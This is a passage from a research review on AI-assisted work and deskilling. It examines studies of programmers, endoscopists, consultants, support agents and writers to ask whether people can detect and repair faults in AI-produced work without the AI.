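Testing the same people with and without the AI would be most informative. People who can repair a fault alone but fail with the AI are probably following its bad suggestions. Those who succeed only with the AI have a weakness that will do little harm until the AI fails.

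Apartsin and Aperstein have designed a test in which people can use AI. Their model, CoRe-3, divides work with AI into three skills. Framing means specifying the task before the AI starts, Judging means finding what is wrong with its output, and Steering means giving instructions that correct it. Judging therefore covers noticing a failure and part of diagnosing it, while Steering is repair through the AI.

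The learner begins with a vague problem that has two or three hidden gaps and tries to specify it. A language model then produces a plausible solution with two to four deliberate flaws. The learner lists the flaws and tells the AI what to change, and the cycle repeats with the revised version. Another model grades each skill separately. It compares the learner's list with the planted flaws, counting both false alarms and misses, and grades the learner's instructions to the AI (Steering) by whether the solution improves.

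This could distinguish a person who cannot see a flaw from one who sees it but asks for the wrong correction. So far, Apartsin and Aperstein have tried the scoring only on 80 simulated learners, whose answers came from a language model instructed to be strong or weak at each skill. On a three-point scale, learners who were meant to be strong at Framing scored 0.62 points higher on it than those meant to be weak. The difference was 0.43 points for Steering and 2 points for Judging, but the researchers had guaranteed the Judging result by having strong judges select every planted flaw and weak ones select few and raise false alarms.

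These results show that the grader can detect differences the researchers built in. They provide no evidence that the three skills vary separately in people, and nobody has yet confirmed that all the planted flaws, which a model also wrote, are real. Apartsin and Aperstein plan to have three experts check a sample of the flaws and regrade 40 of the simulated learners' answers, and then test at least 200 real learners. Even if this work supports the scores, a high Steering grade will show that someone can get an AI to repair its work, not that they can repair it without the AI.

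## Do other studies of programmers find the same gap?

Most other studies of programmers find the same gap, though it is usually smaller than the one Sankaranarayanan found. Programmers who use AI tend to get more of the task done but understand the result less well than programmers who write the code themselves. Researchers have mostly measured understanding by giving quizzes or asking programmers to find planted errors, and have rarely asked anyone to repair a broken program alone. Their results are therefore better evidence about the knowledge repair requires than about repair itself.

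### Learning an unfamiliar library

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested 52 developers who used Python at least once a week but had never used Trio, a package of ready-made code for programs that do other work while they wait for something such as a server's reply. Everyone had up to 35 minutes to write a timer that runs alongside other functions and a routine that retrieves records and handles missing ones. All the developers had instructions and could search the web. One of the two groups could also use a chatbot built on OpenAI's GPT-4o, which saw their code and could produce complete solutions. Afterwards, everyone took a 14-question quiz without AI.

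Anthropic, which hosted the research, reports that the AI users averaged 50% on the quiz and the others 67%. The gap is probably nearer 15 percentage points than 17, because Shen and Tamkin report a difference of 4.15 points out of 27, and the chart in Anthropic's summary shows about 65% for the group without AI. If AI made no difference, a gap this large would arise by chance about once in a hundred experiments. AI users finished about two minutes sooner on average, but that difference could easily be due to chance. However, all 26 AI users completed the second task, while four of the 26 people without AI ran out of time.

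The gap was largest on the debugging questions, where people had to identify and diagnose errors, and smallest on the questions about reading code, though Shen and Tamkin had not planned to compare types of question. The debugging questions are the quiz's closest measure of corrective competence, but they did not require anyone to write a fix.

People without AI had more practice with errors, running into a median of three while programming, compared with one for AI users. Some of their errors came from leaving out `await`, the keyword that Sankaranarayanan removed to create the planted fault. Trio gives a warning when `await` is missing, so people who wrote their own code often had to work out what the keyword does, and the quiz then tested the same idea. Shen and Tamkin think this group learned to debug by resolving such errors unaided. That is plausible, but they did not test it, for example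 by giving AI users broken code to fix.

In Sankaranarayanan's experiment, the people who repaired more had also spent longer thinking about code, which might explain why they did better. Shen and Tamkin's two groups worked for about equally long and still differed, so total time on the task cannot be the whole explanation. The AI users spent much less of that time coding, though.

Anthropic describes the participants as mostly junior, but 29 of the 52 had been coding for at least seven years. People without AI scored higher at every level of experience. Evidently, even an experienced programmer can work with an unfamiliar library and learn little about it, as Ginac's argument about veterans who join a new codebase would suggest.

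In the main study, the group assigned to work without AI did not use it. In two pilot studies, roughly a quarter to a third of the people given the same instruction had used AI anyway, so Shen and Tamkin switched to another recruitment platform and checked screen recordings.

### Six ways of using the chatbot

Shen and Tamkin also used the recordings to sort 24 of the 26 AI users into six patterns.

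| Pattern | What people did | People | Average quiz score | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generation then comprehension | Had the AI write the code, then asked questions about it | 2 | 86% | 24 minutes |
| Hybrid code-explanation | Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 68% | 24 minutes |
| Conceptual inquiry | Asked only about concepts and fixed their own errors | 7 | 65% | 22 minutes |
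| AI delegation | Had the AI write everything | 4 | 39% | 19.5 minutes |
| Progressive AI reliance | Began with a question or two and ended by delegating all the code | 4 | 35% | 22 minutes |
| Iterative AI debugging | Repeatedly had the AI check or fix their code | 4 | 24% | 31 minutes |

The twelve people in the top three rows averaged 69%, about the same as the group without AI. The other twelve AI users averaged 33%, so the whole loss came from them. The higher scorers were no slower, taking about 23 minutes compared with 24 for the others.

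People chose their own pattern, so the comparison doesn't show that the other twelve would have scored 69% if they had asked better questions. Sankaranarayanan's comparison between "consultants" and "contractors" has the same weakness. The groups are also tiny, and the best result comes from just two people.

People who had the AI do their debugging scored lowest, perhaps because they learned least about why their code failed. But the causation may run the other way, since people who are struggling have more bugs to send to the AI.

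Nine people typed out the AI's code by hand and nine pasted it, with no notable difference in their scores. This is some evidence that people learn from working out what the code should be rather than from spending extra minutes looking at it.

### Searching for planted errors

Oertel and colleagues compared each participant's performance across three conditions. They gave 35 students, academics and professional developers three small Java programming tasks. Each participant solved one task without AI, solved another with a chatbot and only read the description of the third. Participants then searched for planted errors in their own two solutions and in one the researchers had prepared for the third task.

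| | Own code | Code produced with the chatbot | Unseen code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted errors found | 88.5% | 80% | 66.9% |
| Average time searching | 2 min 3 s | 2 min 33 s | 4 min 8 s |
| Estimated seconds per error found | 32.5 | 41.6 | 87.2 |

People found 11% more errors in their own code than in code they had produced with the chatbot, and spent 20% less time searching. Oertel and colleagues tested only the combined measure in the bottom row for significance. After adjusting for differences between people and tasks, they found that participants needed about 22% less time per error in their own code. This result is barely statistically significant (*p* = 0.043), and the data are consistent with a true saving between 1% and 38%. The difference between chatbot code and unseen code is much more certain (*p* < 0.001).

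That second comparison complicates the idea of a fragile expert. People spent about 55 seconds less per error on code they had written themselves than on unseen code, and 46 seconds less on code they had produced with a chatbot. People who prompt a model, judge its answer and fit it into a program apparently learn a good deal about the result. The comparison is slightly unfair because the unseen programs contained five errors and the others four, but this is unlikely to explain such a large difference.

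The chatbot also cut the average programming time from nearly 25 minutes to 14.5, but added half a minute to the search for errors. The time saved is worthwhile if the additional errors people missed do no harm. However, each task required only one method, a short named block of code. Three participants saw little or no difference in their understanding of such small programs, but expected one in larger programs.

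The average also hides a difference between light and heavy users. Oertel and colleagues measured how much of each person's final program came from the model, and how much of the task description the person had copied into the prompts. People who did more of either took longer to find errors, especially if they did both. The time also rose by about a third for each point higher that people rated their own proficiency with language models on a five-point scale. The researchers had not planned this analysis, so it is better treated as a lead for later studies.

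Participants were partly aware of the problem. Of the 33 who rated their understanding of both programs, 12 rated it higher for their own code, 3 rated it higher for the chatbot's code, and 18 rated it the same for both. One admitted checking the generated code only with the tests: "tests pass, zap, done. That's a problem for my future self."

The chatbot ran on Qwen3-32B, a small model that the researchers hosted themselves to protect participants' data. They used a compressed version and switched off its step-by-step reasoning to get faster answers. Participants had to sort out the model's mistakes, which may have taught them something about the code. A stronger model would leave less to correct and might widen the gap. Oertel and colleagues also suggest that a stronger model could narrow it, because better code would match what developers expect and be easier to understand.

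### Students, chatbots and coding agents

In September 2026, Bergh reported an experiment that looked at whether the gap lasts beyond the day, a question Sankaranarayanan left open. Fifty-five computing students, nearly all beginners, completed three short functions in the language C. Some could use ChatGPT and the others Google with its AI features switched off. The ChatGPT group scored 89% on the code and the Google group 69%.

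But ChatGPT users did worse than the others on ten questions about programming concepts and the code they had submitted. They scored 41% immediately afterwards and 39% two days later, while the others scored 53% and 52%. Neither group forgot noticeably faster, so the gap probably formed while they were programming. After two days, 12 of the 29 ChatGPT users could not recall a single line of their own submission, compared with 1 of the 26 others.

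Time spent on the tasks is a more serious rival explanation here than in Shen and Tamkin's experiment, because ChatGPT users spent 16 minutes and the others spent 24. Bergh treats that difference as one way the tool may have caused the gap, since students who can get an answer quickly will usually stop earlier.

Balepur and colleagues' comparison of a coding agent with a limited chatbot shows more directly what happens when people stop writing code. Both tools ran on GPT-4.1. Students who used the agent built more accurate games in less time, but they scored more than 0.8 standard deviations lower on questions about their own code, a difference conventionally considered large.

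The students did worse on three of the four kinds of question, but not on questions about how the website would change if a piece of code changed. This doesn't fit well with the idea of a fragile expert, because those questions probably come closest to diagnosis. But each student answered at most three of them, so the test may have missed a moderate difference.

Balepur and colleagues also looked at how people used the agent. Seven students who accepted its changes one file at a time averaged 78% on the questions, compared with 62% for six who accepted changes by sending the next prompt. The file-by-file group had also done better on the programming quiz at the start, so some of the difference probably existed beforehand. Even this group scored below the average chatbot user, so reviewing code was apparently not a full substitute for writing it, at least in the hour or so these students had.

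Asking for explanations did not go with better understanding, though it had among Shen and Tamkin's participants and Sankaranarayanan's consultants. The six students who asked the agent to explain the code averaged 64%, the lowest of any prompting style. The nine students whose prompts named specific pieces of code, such as the tag that should hold a message, averaged 74%, the highest. One explanation is that a request like "First, explain the whole project" takes no knowledge to write and produces an answer that is easy to skim, while a student who names the right tag has already worked out part of the solution.

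### Weaker and null results

Qiao, Shihab and colleagues (2025), in *Faster but Not Wiser*, found no loss of understanding. Fifteen graduate students each added two features to a 3,818-line sports application, one without AI and one with the coding assistant GitHub Copilot. After adding each feature, they answered eight questions about the code, such as which function to inspect for a given bug. They worked faster and passed more automated tests with Copilot, but their comprehension scores hardly differed (*p* = 0.59).

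Qiao and colleagues emphasise that understanding did not rise with performance, but it did not fall either. This is hard to interpret because everyone used Copilot in the second task, after half an hour with the same application, when they should already have understood it better. That familiarity could have hidden any reduction in learning caused by Copilot. With only 15 participants, the study could also easily have missed a moderate effect in either direction.

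After writing something, the students who understood the code best went back to inspect it 4.7 times as often as students with lower scores. This fits the results for careful reviewers in Balepur and colleagues' experiment. In both studies, it is unclear whether checking produces understanding or people who understand more are more inclined to check.

Alakmeh and colleagues (2026) also found no major difference in comprehension between people who worked with and without AI, according to the summary by Oertel and colleagues. But they classed some of their 21 participants as "AI-steered". These developers performed well only with AI's help and struggled to understand code or apply what they had learned to new tasks, which is close to the definition of a fragile expert. The average result doesn't show this group, and with so few participants divided into several types, the study provides little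 evidence of how common such developers are.

The largest null result comes from professional developers. In *Echoes of AI* (2025), Borg and colleagues ran an experiment with 151 participants. Some added a feature to a program with or without AI. Different developers then extended the resulting code without AI, and there was no significant difference between code written with AI and code written without it.

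This is evidence about the code, not about its author's understanding. Everyone in the second phase was new to the code they received, so that phase did not test whether the original developers could maintain their own code. Suppose a developer has an AI write an online booking page and then leaves the company. If the page is clear and well organised, her replacement may learn to maintain it as easily as one the developer had written by hand, even if the developer never understood the page and could not have fixed it herself.

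The result from Borg and colleagues is some evidence against one explanation for Sankaranarayanan's findings, that novices with unrestricted AI failed at the repair because AI-written code is unusually hard for anyone to follow. However, Borg's participants were far more experienced and worked on a different kind of program.

When a program fails, a firm can normally turn to the person who built it, who has a head start in finding the fault. In Oertel and colleagues' experiment, people needed less than half as long to find an error in their own code as in a stranger's. A fragile expert may have lost some of that head start even if their code is good, so good code is less reassuring for an employer than it first appears.

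### What working developers report

Experiments last an hour or two, while professionals may work on the same system for years. *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (Latif, Raihan and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 116 people in Bangladesh who use AI coding assistants, 89 of them software engineers. All but one (99.1%) had accepted AI-written code that later turned out to contain a subtle bug, and 93.1% agreed that an AI had solved a problem for them in a way they could not explain afterwards.

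These figures are less alarming than they sound. Latif and colleagues counted anyone who had run into the problem even once in their career, and they did not ask the same questions about code that people had written themselves or copied from a website. Nearly every programmer has probably accepted a subtle bug from those sources too. The survey confirms that professionals run into the problem, but it cannot show that AI makes it more common.

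The researchers also watched 14 developers build a small web application with their usual tools. Partway through, they asked each developer to explain, fix or change part of what they had just made. People who had written the critical code themselves went straight to the right file, while three others could not find the code. One of those three had earlier noticed the AI's reasoning going wrong and stopped it, but he could not locate a small bug in the finished program.

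Two developers were exceptions. They had typed very little but were just as quick as those who had written everything. Their teams had given the AI standing instructions about how to organise code, so it produced a structure they already knew. They understood the program through their teams' conventions rather than from writing it. This means that someone can delegate most of the typing and still know where to look.

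Latif and colleagues conclude that understanding was linked to authorship or shared conventions, not to seniority. The link to authorship and conventions fits their observations, but the claim about seniority is doubtful. All three people who could not find their code were juniors, and the two whose conventions helped them were a mid-level and a senior developer. One junior did go straight to the right file, so inexperience is not decisive. In the survey, about half of the people with at least eight years' experience said they read every line of AI-written code before running it, compared with roughly a tenth of those with less. Seniority therefore seems to matter, perhaps because experience makes people read more carefully.

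Developers also report that AI changes how they debug. Mali, Leinonen and Edwards (2026), in *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience*, asked 48 people, including 33 software engineers, to rate how well statements described their work with and without AI. On a five-point scale, agreement with a statement about stepping through code in a debugger fell from 3.9 without AI to 2.7 with it. A debugger pauses a program so that the user can inspect it line by line, and is one of the main ways to find the cause of a failure. Respondents also said that, when using AI, they more often lost track of what their code was supposed to do.

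Yet developers who used AI rated finding and fixing bugs almost the same with it (4.0) as without it (4.2). Nine people who had never programmed with AI expected a drop of nearly two points. One likely reason is that the AI now does some of the tracing, so developers still fix bugs but less often find the cause themselves. Mali and colleagues asked only about perceptions, so their survey cannot show whether these developers could still fix the bugs alone, but it suggests that they are getting less practice at finding the cause.

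### Samples, tools and tests

The language models in these experiments are much less capable than those programmers now use. Most participants also worked with a chatbot, so they had to decide what to ask and where to put the answer. Shen and Tamkin expect a larger loss from coding agents, which require less of the user, and Balepur and colleagues' comparison supports this. The effect of current agents on professionals who use them every day could therefore be quite different from the results in the table, and may well be worse.

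| Study | Sample | Tool | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shen and Tamkin | 52 developers | Chatbot (GPT-4o) | Quiz on a new library | 50% with AI, 65 to 67% without |
| Oertel and colleagues | 35 students, academics and developers | Chatbot (Qwen3-32B) | Search for planted errors | Found 80% in code produced with AI, 88.5% in own code, 66.9% in unseen code |
| Bergh | 55 students | ChatGPT | Recall at once and after two days | 41% and 39% with AI, 53% and 52% without |
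| Balepur and colleagues | 54 students | Agent or limited chatbot (GPT-4.1) | Questions about their own code | Agent users did worse, except on the effects of changes |
| Qiao and colleagues | 15 graduate students | GitHub Copilot | Questions about an existing application | No significant difference |
| Alakmeh and colleagues | 21 participants | AI assistance | Comprehension | No major difference on average |
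| Borg and colleagues | 151 participants, mostly professionals | AI assistants | Other developers extended the code | No significant difference |
| Latif and colleagues | 116 surveyed, 14 observed | Their usual tools | Survey, and a request to explain, fix or change their own application | 93.1% had been unable to explain an AI's solution; 3 of 14 could not find the relevant code |
| Mali and colleagues | 48 people, 33 of them software engineers | Their usual tools | Ratings of work with and without AI | Less use of debuggers, but little change in finding and fixing bugs |

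## What happens in other occupations when the AI is taken away?

The results conflict. After four Polish clinics introduced AI, experienced doctors working without it found fewer growths than they had before. Management consultants who had done data science with ChatGPT knew no more about the subject afterwards than colleagues who had worked without it. But customer-support agents kept some of their gains when their AI tool failed, and people who practised writing with AI wrote better the next day, when they no longer had it.

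Nearly all of this research measures how well people do a task unaided, so it is better evidence on whether skills fade or fail to form than on whether people can repair work they produced with AI.

### Colonoscopy in Poland

The main evidence that people who are already skilled can get worse is *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025, *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*). In a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera on a flexible tube to search the large bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The AI analyses the camera's video and marks suspected growths on the screen. The usual measure of a doctor's performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

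The clinics introduced the AI in late 2021 for a trial that used it on some days and not on others. Budzyń and colleagues compared only examinations done without AI, from roughly three months before its introduction and three months after. The 19 doctors averaged almost 28 years' experience, and each had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

They found an adenoma in 226 of 795 examinations (28.4%) before the AI arrived and in 145 of 648 (22.4%) afterwards. This fall of 6 percentage points is unlikely to be chance (*p* = 0.009), but its size is uncertain (95% interval 1.6 to 10.5 points). The fall remained after adjusting for patients' age and sex.

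This is a before-and-after comparison, so anything else that changed that winter, including the patients, could explain the fall. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the clinics used the free capacity to take more people from their waiting lists. The number of examinations in the study, with and without AI, rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second. People from the waiting lists may have been less likely to have adenomas, for reasons that age and sex do not capture.

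The examinations with AI give some support to this explanation. Doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of them, also below the 28.4% they found before they had any AI. In randomised trials, this kind of AI raises detection by about 8 percentage points on average, so with similar patients the rate with AI should have been higher than before. Perhaps the later patients had fewer adenomas. Budzyń and colleagues prefer another interpretation, that the doctors' own detection had fallen and the AI made up for only part of the loss. If they are right, the randomised trials may have overstated the benefit of AI, because the doctors in those trials also alternated between working with and without it.

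The decline could also be regression to the mean, since an unusually good few months tend to be followed by more ordinary ones, whether or not anything has changed. The clinic with the highest initial rate, 39.7%, fell by 12 points, while the two clinics that started at about 22% fell less. The rate for the five female doctors fell from 37.5% to 22.4%, and the rate for the fourteen men fell from 25.2% to 22.4%. The published counts imply that about two-thirds of the total decline came from the five women's patients. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that regression to the mean could explain the large falls at the best clinics. They also had no record of how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, so they could not check whether the doctors had begun to hurry.

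In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, also advised caution about blaming AI alone. The October 2026 review *Augmentation or erosion?* found direct evidence of deskilling among clinicians in only this one study, and called it an early signal.

Even if the AI did cause the fall, the doctors may not have lost any skill. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that people who get used to a machine's prompts become less motivated and less focused without them, and Romańczyk told Fortune (2025) that he suspected overreliance. If so, the doctors became careless rather than less skilled, and three months seems a short time in which to lose an ability built up over decades. Researchers could use Ginac's test for carelessness to tell which happened, by telling some of the doctors that their detection had dropped and seeing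 whether it recovered within days.

### A Norwegian follow-up

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, found no such loss. Thirteen doctors at three Norwegian clinics performed 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it and after the researchers took it away. The researchers measured the share of examinations in which a doctor found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more, because the national registry records polyp size without laboratory confirmation that a polyp is an adenoma.

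| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The inexperienced doctors found more polyps with the AI. When they later worked without it, they found about as many as they had before using it, after the researchers adjusted for differences between patients. The experienced doctors' results hardly changed.

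For the experienced Norwegian group, the odds of finding a polyp were 7% lower after AI than before, and the data are consistent with anything from 24% lower to 12% higher. The Polish doctors' odds fell by 31%. The Norwegian data are evidence against a lasting loss that large, but they don't rule out a smaller one.

Pedersen and colleagues, whose team shares a member with the Polish one, point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days when they worked without it, while the Norwegians had stopped. Any decline might therefore disappear once doctors no longer expect the AI's help. That fits the idea that the Polish doctors were paying less attention. Another possible explanation is that the experienced Norwegians had little to lose when the AI was removed, because they had gained nothing from it in the first place. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that some of them may have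 been averse to using it.

In the Norwegian study, every doctor went through the phases in the same order, and the inexperienced ones took well over a year. They would normally have improved in that time, which could have hidden a loss. Three of the seven also performed 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase.

Two other studies found no sign of harm either. According to Pedersen and colleagues, Okumura and colleagues followed doctors for three years after AI arrived and found that detection without it held steady, though ordinary learning over such a long period could again have masked a decline. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reported that doctors trained with AI later performed better colonoscopies than those trained conventionally, but the study compared only six doctors.

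### Consultants doing data science

In *GenAI as an Exoskeleton*, Wiles, Krayer and colleagues tested whether people gain a new skill, not whether they lose an existing one as in the colonoscopy studies. Their trial, run at Boston Consulting Group in March and April 2024, is separate from the experiment with 758 of the firm's consultants that Sankaranarayanan cites.

The 487 consultants who completed the trial were not data scientists, and most could barely code. Each attempted two of three tasks, with up to 90 minutes for each: writing Python code to clean and combine customer data, answering questions about statistical models, and predicting football results. One group had GPT-4 and some training in how to prompt it. The other had training in using Google and sites such as Stack Overflow, where programmers answer each other's questions. The researchers designed the tasks so that GPT-4 was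 useful but gave a wrong answer on its own. Current models could probably do the tasks alone, so a consultant using one today might contribute and learn less.

Consultants with GPT-4 scored 49 percentage points higher on coding than consultants without it, 20 points higher on statistics and 18 points higher on prediction. In coding, they scored 14 points below the firm's data scientists, who had worked without AI, compared with 63 points below for the consultants without GPT-4. Both groups of consultants then answered five questions about data science without ChatGPT, and they did equally well.

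Wiles and colleagues compare the AI to an exoskeleton, which makes its wearer stronger only while it is on. They conclude that consultants retained little or no knowledge, but this goes a little beyond their result. They did not ask the five questions beforehand, so they cannot tell whether neither group learned anything or both learned the same amount. Five questions are also very few, and many consultants presumably already knew the answer to one of them, the chance of getting three heads in three coin tosses.

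The finished work therefore revealed little about its author's knowledge. The trial does not show whether the consultants were fragile experts, though, because nobody asked them to fix their code without ChatGPT.

The consultants did no worse than their colleagues, but in Shen and Tamkin's experiment, programmers who used AI knew less about a new library than those who did not. The results may differ because Shen and Tamkin's comparison group mostly finished their tasks without AI and learned from doing so, while Wiles and colleagues' comparison group got most of the coding task wrong. People probably learn less from being stuck for 90 minutes.

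### Ten minutes of help

Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, found that using AI for only about ten minutes hurt people's later performance without it. They ran three randomised experiments with 1,222 people, with GPT-5 as the AI. Two tested arithmetic with fractions and the third tested reading comprehension.

In the reading experiment, both groups answered five practice questions and then three test questions, and could skip any question. During practice, one group had GPT-5 in a sidebar and the other had a sidebar of general test-taking tips, so that both groups lost a sidebar when the test began. People who had used the AI solved 76% of the test questions and skipped 8%. The others solved 89% and skipped 1%.

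Skipping could account for up to about half of the 13-point gap, if people would otherwise have solved the questions they skipped. Skipping also matters for repair, because someone who gives up early will miss a fault they could have found. Liu and colleagues did not test this.

Liu and colleagues suggest that quick answers change people's sense of how long a problem should take, so working alone feels harder. They also suggest that people who never struggle with a problem do not find out what they can do. Lost skill is an unlikely explanation, because adults do not forget how to read in ten minutes. The comparison group may also have done better because it was warmed up. It had just answered five questions alone, while many of the AI users had done little of the work themselves.

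How people used the AI also mattered. In the second fractions experiment, those who asked it directly for answers did worse on the test than everyone else and worse than they had done at the start. Those who asked for hints seemed to avoid most of the harm. But people chose how to use the AI, so those who asked for hints may have been more motivated to begin with.

Liu and colleagues tested people immediately, so they cannot say how long the effect lasts. In some settings it may last for weeks. Knowledge at Wharton describes research in which students practising a strategy game could use AI whenever they liked, and they were still behind weeks after the training ended. Some students used the AI even though they knew it was bad for them.

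### Customer support during outages

The best evidence that gains can survive in a real job comes from *Generative AI at Work* (2025), in which Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied more than 5,000 customer-support agents who answered technical questions by text chat. The agents' AI tool, based on a version of GPT-3 and dating from 2020 and 2021, suggested replies that they could send, edit or ignore. Agents with the tool resolved about 15% more problems per hour on average, and novices gained the most.

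Sometimes the tool broke down and stopped making suggestions. The outages were a natural test of how agents work without it, because they were unplanned and the agents still had to serve customers. The agents lost part of their productivity gain but were still more productive than before they got the tool. Those who had used it for longer kept more of the gain, especially if they had followed its suggestions closely.

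Surprisingly, close followers kept the most, though one would expect them to be the most dependent. But agents also learn from suggested replies. An agent who has sent a good answer to a common question thirty times can probably type it from memory. A measure of overall productivity cannot show whether she has become better at diagnosing a problem she has never seen.

Both the Polish doctors and these agents worked without AI for a while in the middle of a longer period of using it, and the doctors did worse than before while the agents did better. The agents' result rests on a stronger comparison. The company introduced the tool at different times for different agents, so the researchers could compare agents who had it with agents who did not have it yet, while the Polish study had no such group.

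### Practising cover letters

In *Coach not crutch*, Lira, Rogers and colleagues (2025) found that AI can improve people's skills even when they put in less effort. In the first experiment, 2,238 people took a short lesson on five principles of professional writing, such as using fewer words. Some then practised by rewriting a cover letter with an AI tool that applied the principles to their text. Others practised alone or not at all. Everyone then rewrote a new letter without AI.

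People who had practised with the AI wrote better letters than those who had practised alone, a small to moderate difference of 0.38 standard deviations. The advantage was just as large a day later. The AI group had spent slightly less time practising and pressed about a quarter as many keys. When the researchers described the experiment to 150 other people, almost two-thirds predicted the opposite result.

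GPT-4o rated the letters on the same five principles that the tool had applied, so people might have scored well simply by copying the tool's style. The researchers therefore also showed pairs of letters to human judges, who did not know how the writers had practised, and asked which applicant they would rather interview. The improvement seems real but modest, since the judges chose a letter 54% of the time when its writer had practised with AI and 50% of the time when its writer had practised alone.

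A second experiment compared practising with AI to getting personal feedback on letters from 49 professional editors, who had an average of 25 years' experience. GPT-4o gave slightly higher ratings to people who had practised with AI than to those who had feedback from an editor, but human judges saw no difference between the two groups. Both groups did better than people who had searched Google for examples and tips.

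A third experiment, with 2,003 people, repeated the first result. Some people did not practise and only looked at a letter that the AI had improved. They learned as much as those who had used the tool, and kept their advantage the next day. The benefit apparently came from seeing a good example rather than from working with AI.

However, AI did better than a form of practice that taught almost nothing. A day after the first experiment, people who had practised alone wrote no better than those who had not practised at all. In programming, people learn a good deal from their own errors, so practising alone is a stronger alternative to AI.

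### Which of these studies measure repair?

None of them tests whether people can repair work that they produced with AI. Some come closer than others.

| Study | AI and date | Time with the AI | Without it | Closest step to repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Budzyń and colleagues | Polyp detector, 2021 to 2022 | About three months, on some days | Worse than before | Noticing growths |
| Pedersen and colleagues | Polyp detector, 2021 to 2025 | Usually about 100 examinations or more | No clear change | Noticing growths |
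| Wiles and colleagues | GPT-4, 2024 | Up to three hours | Same as the comparison group | None, only knowledge |
| Liu and colleagues | GPT-5 | About ten minutes | Worse than the comparison group | None |
| Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond | Based on GPT-3, 2020 to 2021 | Months | Better than before | Solving customers' problems, mostly familiar ones |
| Lira and colleagues | Writing tool, about 2024 | About four minutes | Better than the comparison group | Improving a badly written letter |

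Lira and colleagues' test is the closest to repair, since participants had to improve a poor letter. But they had just learned what counts as a fault, all the faults were visible on the page, and someone else had written the letter. They could also start from scratch without working out what was wrong, which is rarely an option with a large program.

Wiles and colleagues did ask consultants to find errors in part of the statistics task, where they had to say what was wrong with a flawed plan for analysing mortgage data, of the kind an AI might propose. The consultants could use GPT-4, so this measured what they could diagnose with help. The trial could easily have included a real test of repair. The researchers could have altered one step in each consultant's finished code, so that it counted some orders twice and ranked the wrong customers highest, and then asked the consultant to find out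 why without ChatGPT.

### Why some gains last

One likely reason is that people can learn the skill from only some kinds of AI output. A well-written cover letter or a good reply to a customer displays the qualities its reader is trying to learn, but the answer to a fractions problem doesn't show how to get it. Lira and colleagues make the same point, and doubt that their result would carry over to mathematics or programming, where a finished solution often doesn't show the process behind it.

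Good examples are not always enough, though. A box around a polyp is also an example, because it shows a doctor exactly what to look for. The inexperienced Norwegian doctors saw such boxes in a combined total of about 650 examinations, but kept no clear benefit once the AI was taken away. Perhaps they learned to wait for the box instead of searching for polyps themselves, which is the harder part of the job.

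The learner's own effort also matters. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) reports an experiment in which people solved logic puzzles alone, then with AI on request, then alone again. Those who made more independent effort while the AI was available improved more. After accounting for this effort and for initial ability, the researchers found no link between improvement and how often people had asked the AI for help. Lira and colleagues' writers are an exception, because they worked less and learned more. The two results are compatible if AI does harm when it removes effort and gives the learner nothing in return. Such harm may be more common than the benefit Lira and colleagues found. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) cites studies in several fields where people who had practised with unrestricted AI did worse unaided than people who had practised without it.

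Prior skill probably affects what someone can gain or lose, but the evidence is patchy. Novices in customer support and colonoscopy gained the most while they had the AI, but only the support agents kept any of that gain without it. Lira and colleagues found that weak and strong writers benefited equally. The two main colonoscopy studies disagree about whether people who are already skilled lose ability, and the one that found a loss has the weaker design.

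How long people use AI explains less than one might expect about how they do without it. A few minutes of use left participants worse off in Liu and colleagues' study but better off in Lira and colleagues'. Months of use were associated with a decline in Poland and an improvement in customer support. More exposure seems to strengthen whatever people are already learning from the tool. Support agents learned to give good replies, but someone who accepts code without reading it may learn little more than the habit of asking the AI again.

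## Do people notice when the AI is wrong?

People often do not notice when the AI is wrong, even when they know enough to catch the error. In several experiments, professionals who received wrong advice from an AI did worse than people who had no AI. People have to notice a fault before they can diagnose and repair it. A developer who could easily fix the double bookings on a clinic's web page will not do so until something makes her suspect they exist.

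Ginac's test is to prompt people to check the work, which can help show whether they missed an error through carelessness or lack of knowledge. Suppose an AI adds up a budget and counts one department twice. An accountant who only glanced at the total will probably find the mistake once her manager asks her to check it, but someone who cannot follow the spreadsheet will not.

The test is more informative when people find the error after a prompt than when they still miss it. Someone who misses it again may lack the knowledge or may just be skimming again. Ginac points out that instructions to verify do not eliminate lapses of attention, even among experienced operators of automated systems. The prompt also has to be general, because if the accountant is told which line to check, she no longer has to notice the problem herself.

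### Errors that people could have caught

The Boston Consulting Group experiment that Sankaranarayanan cites ran in 2023 with GPT-4. In *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues (2026) divided the 758 consultants between two sets of tasks. One set suited GPT-4, and consultants with access to it worked faster and better. The other 373 consultants got a business case designed so that GPT-4 would go wrong without careful guidance. They had to recommend which of a company's brands had the most growth potential. A spreadsheet seemed to contain everything they needed, but interviews with company insiders included details that changed the answer.

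| | No AI | GPT-4 | GPT-4 and training in prompting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct recommendation | 84.5% | 70.6% | 60% |
| Average time | 38 minutes | 31 minutes | 26 minutes |
| Coherence, out of 10 | 5.9 | 6.9 | 7.3 |

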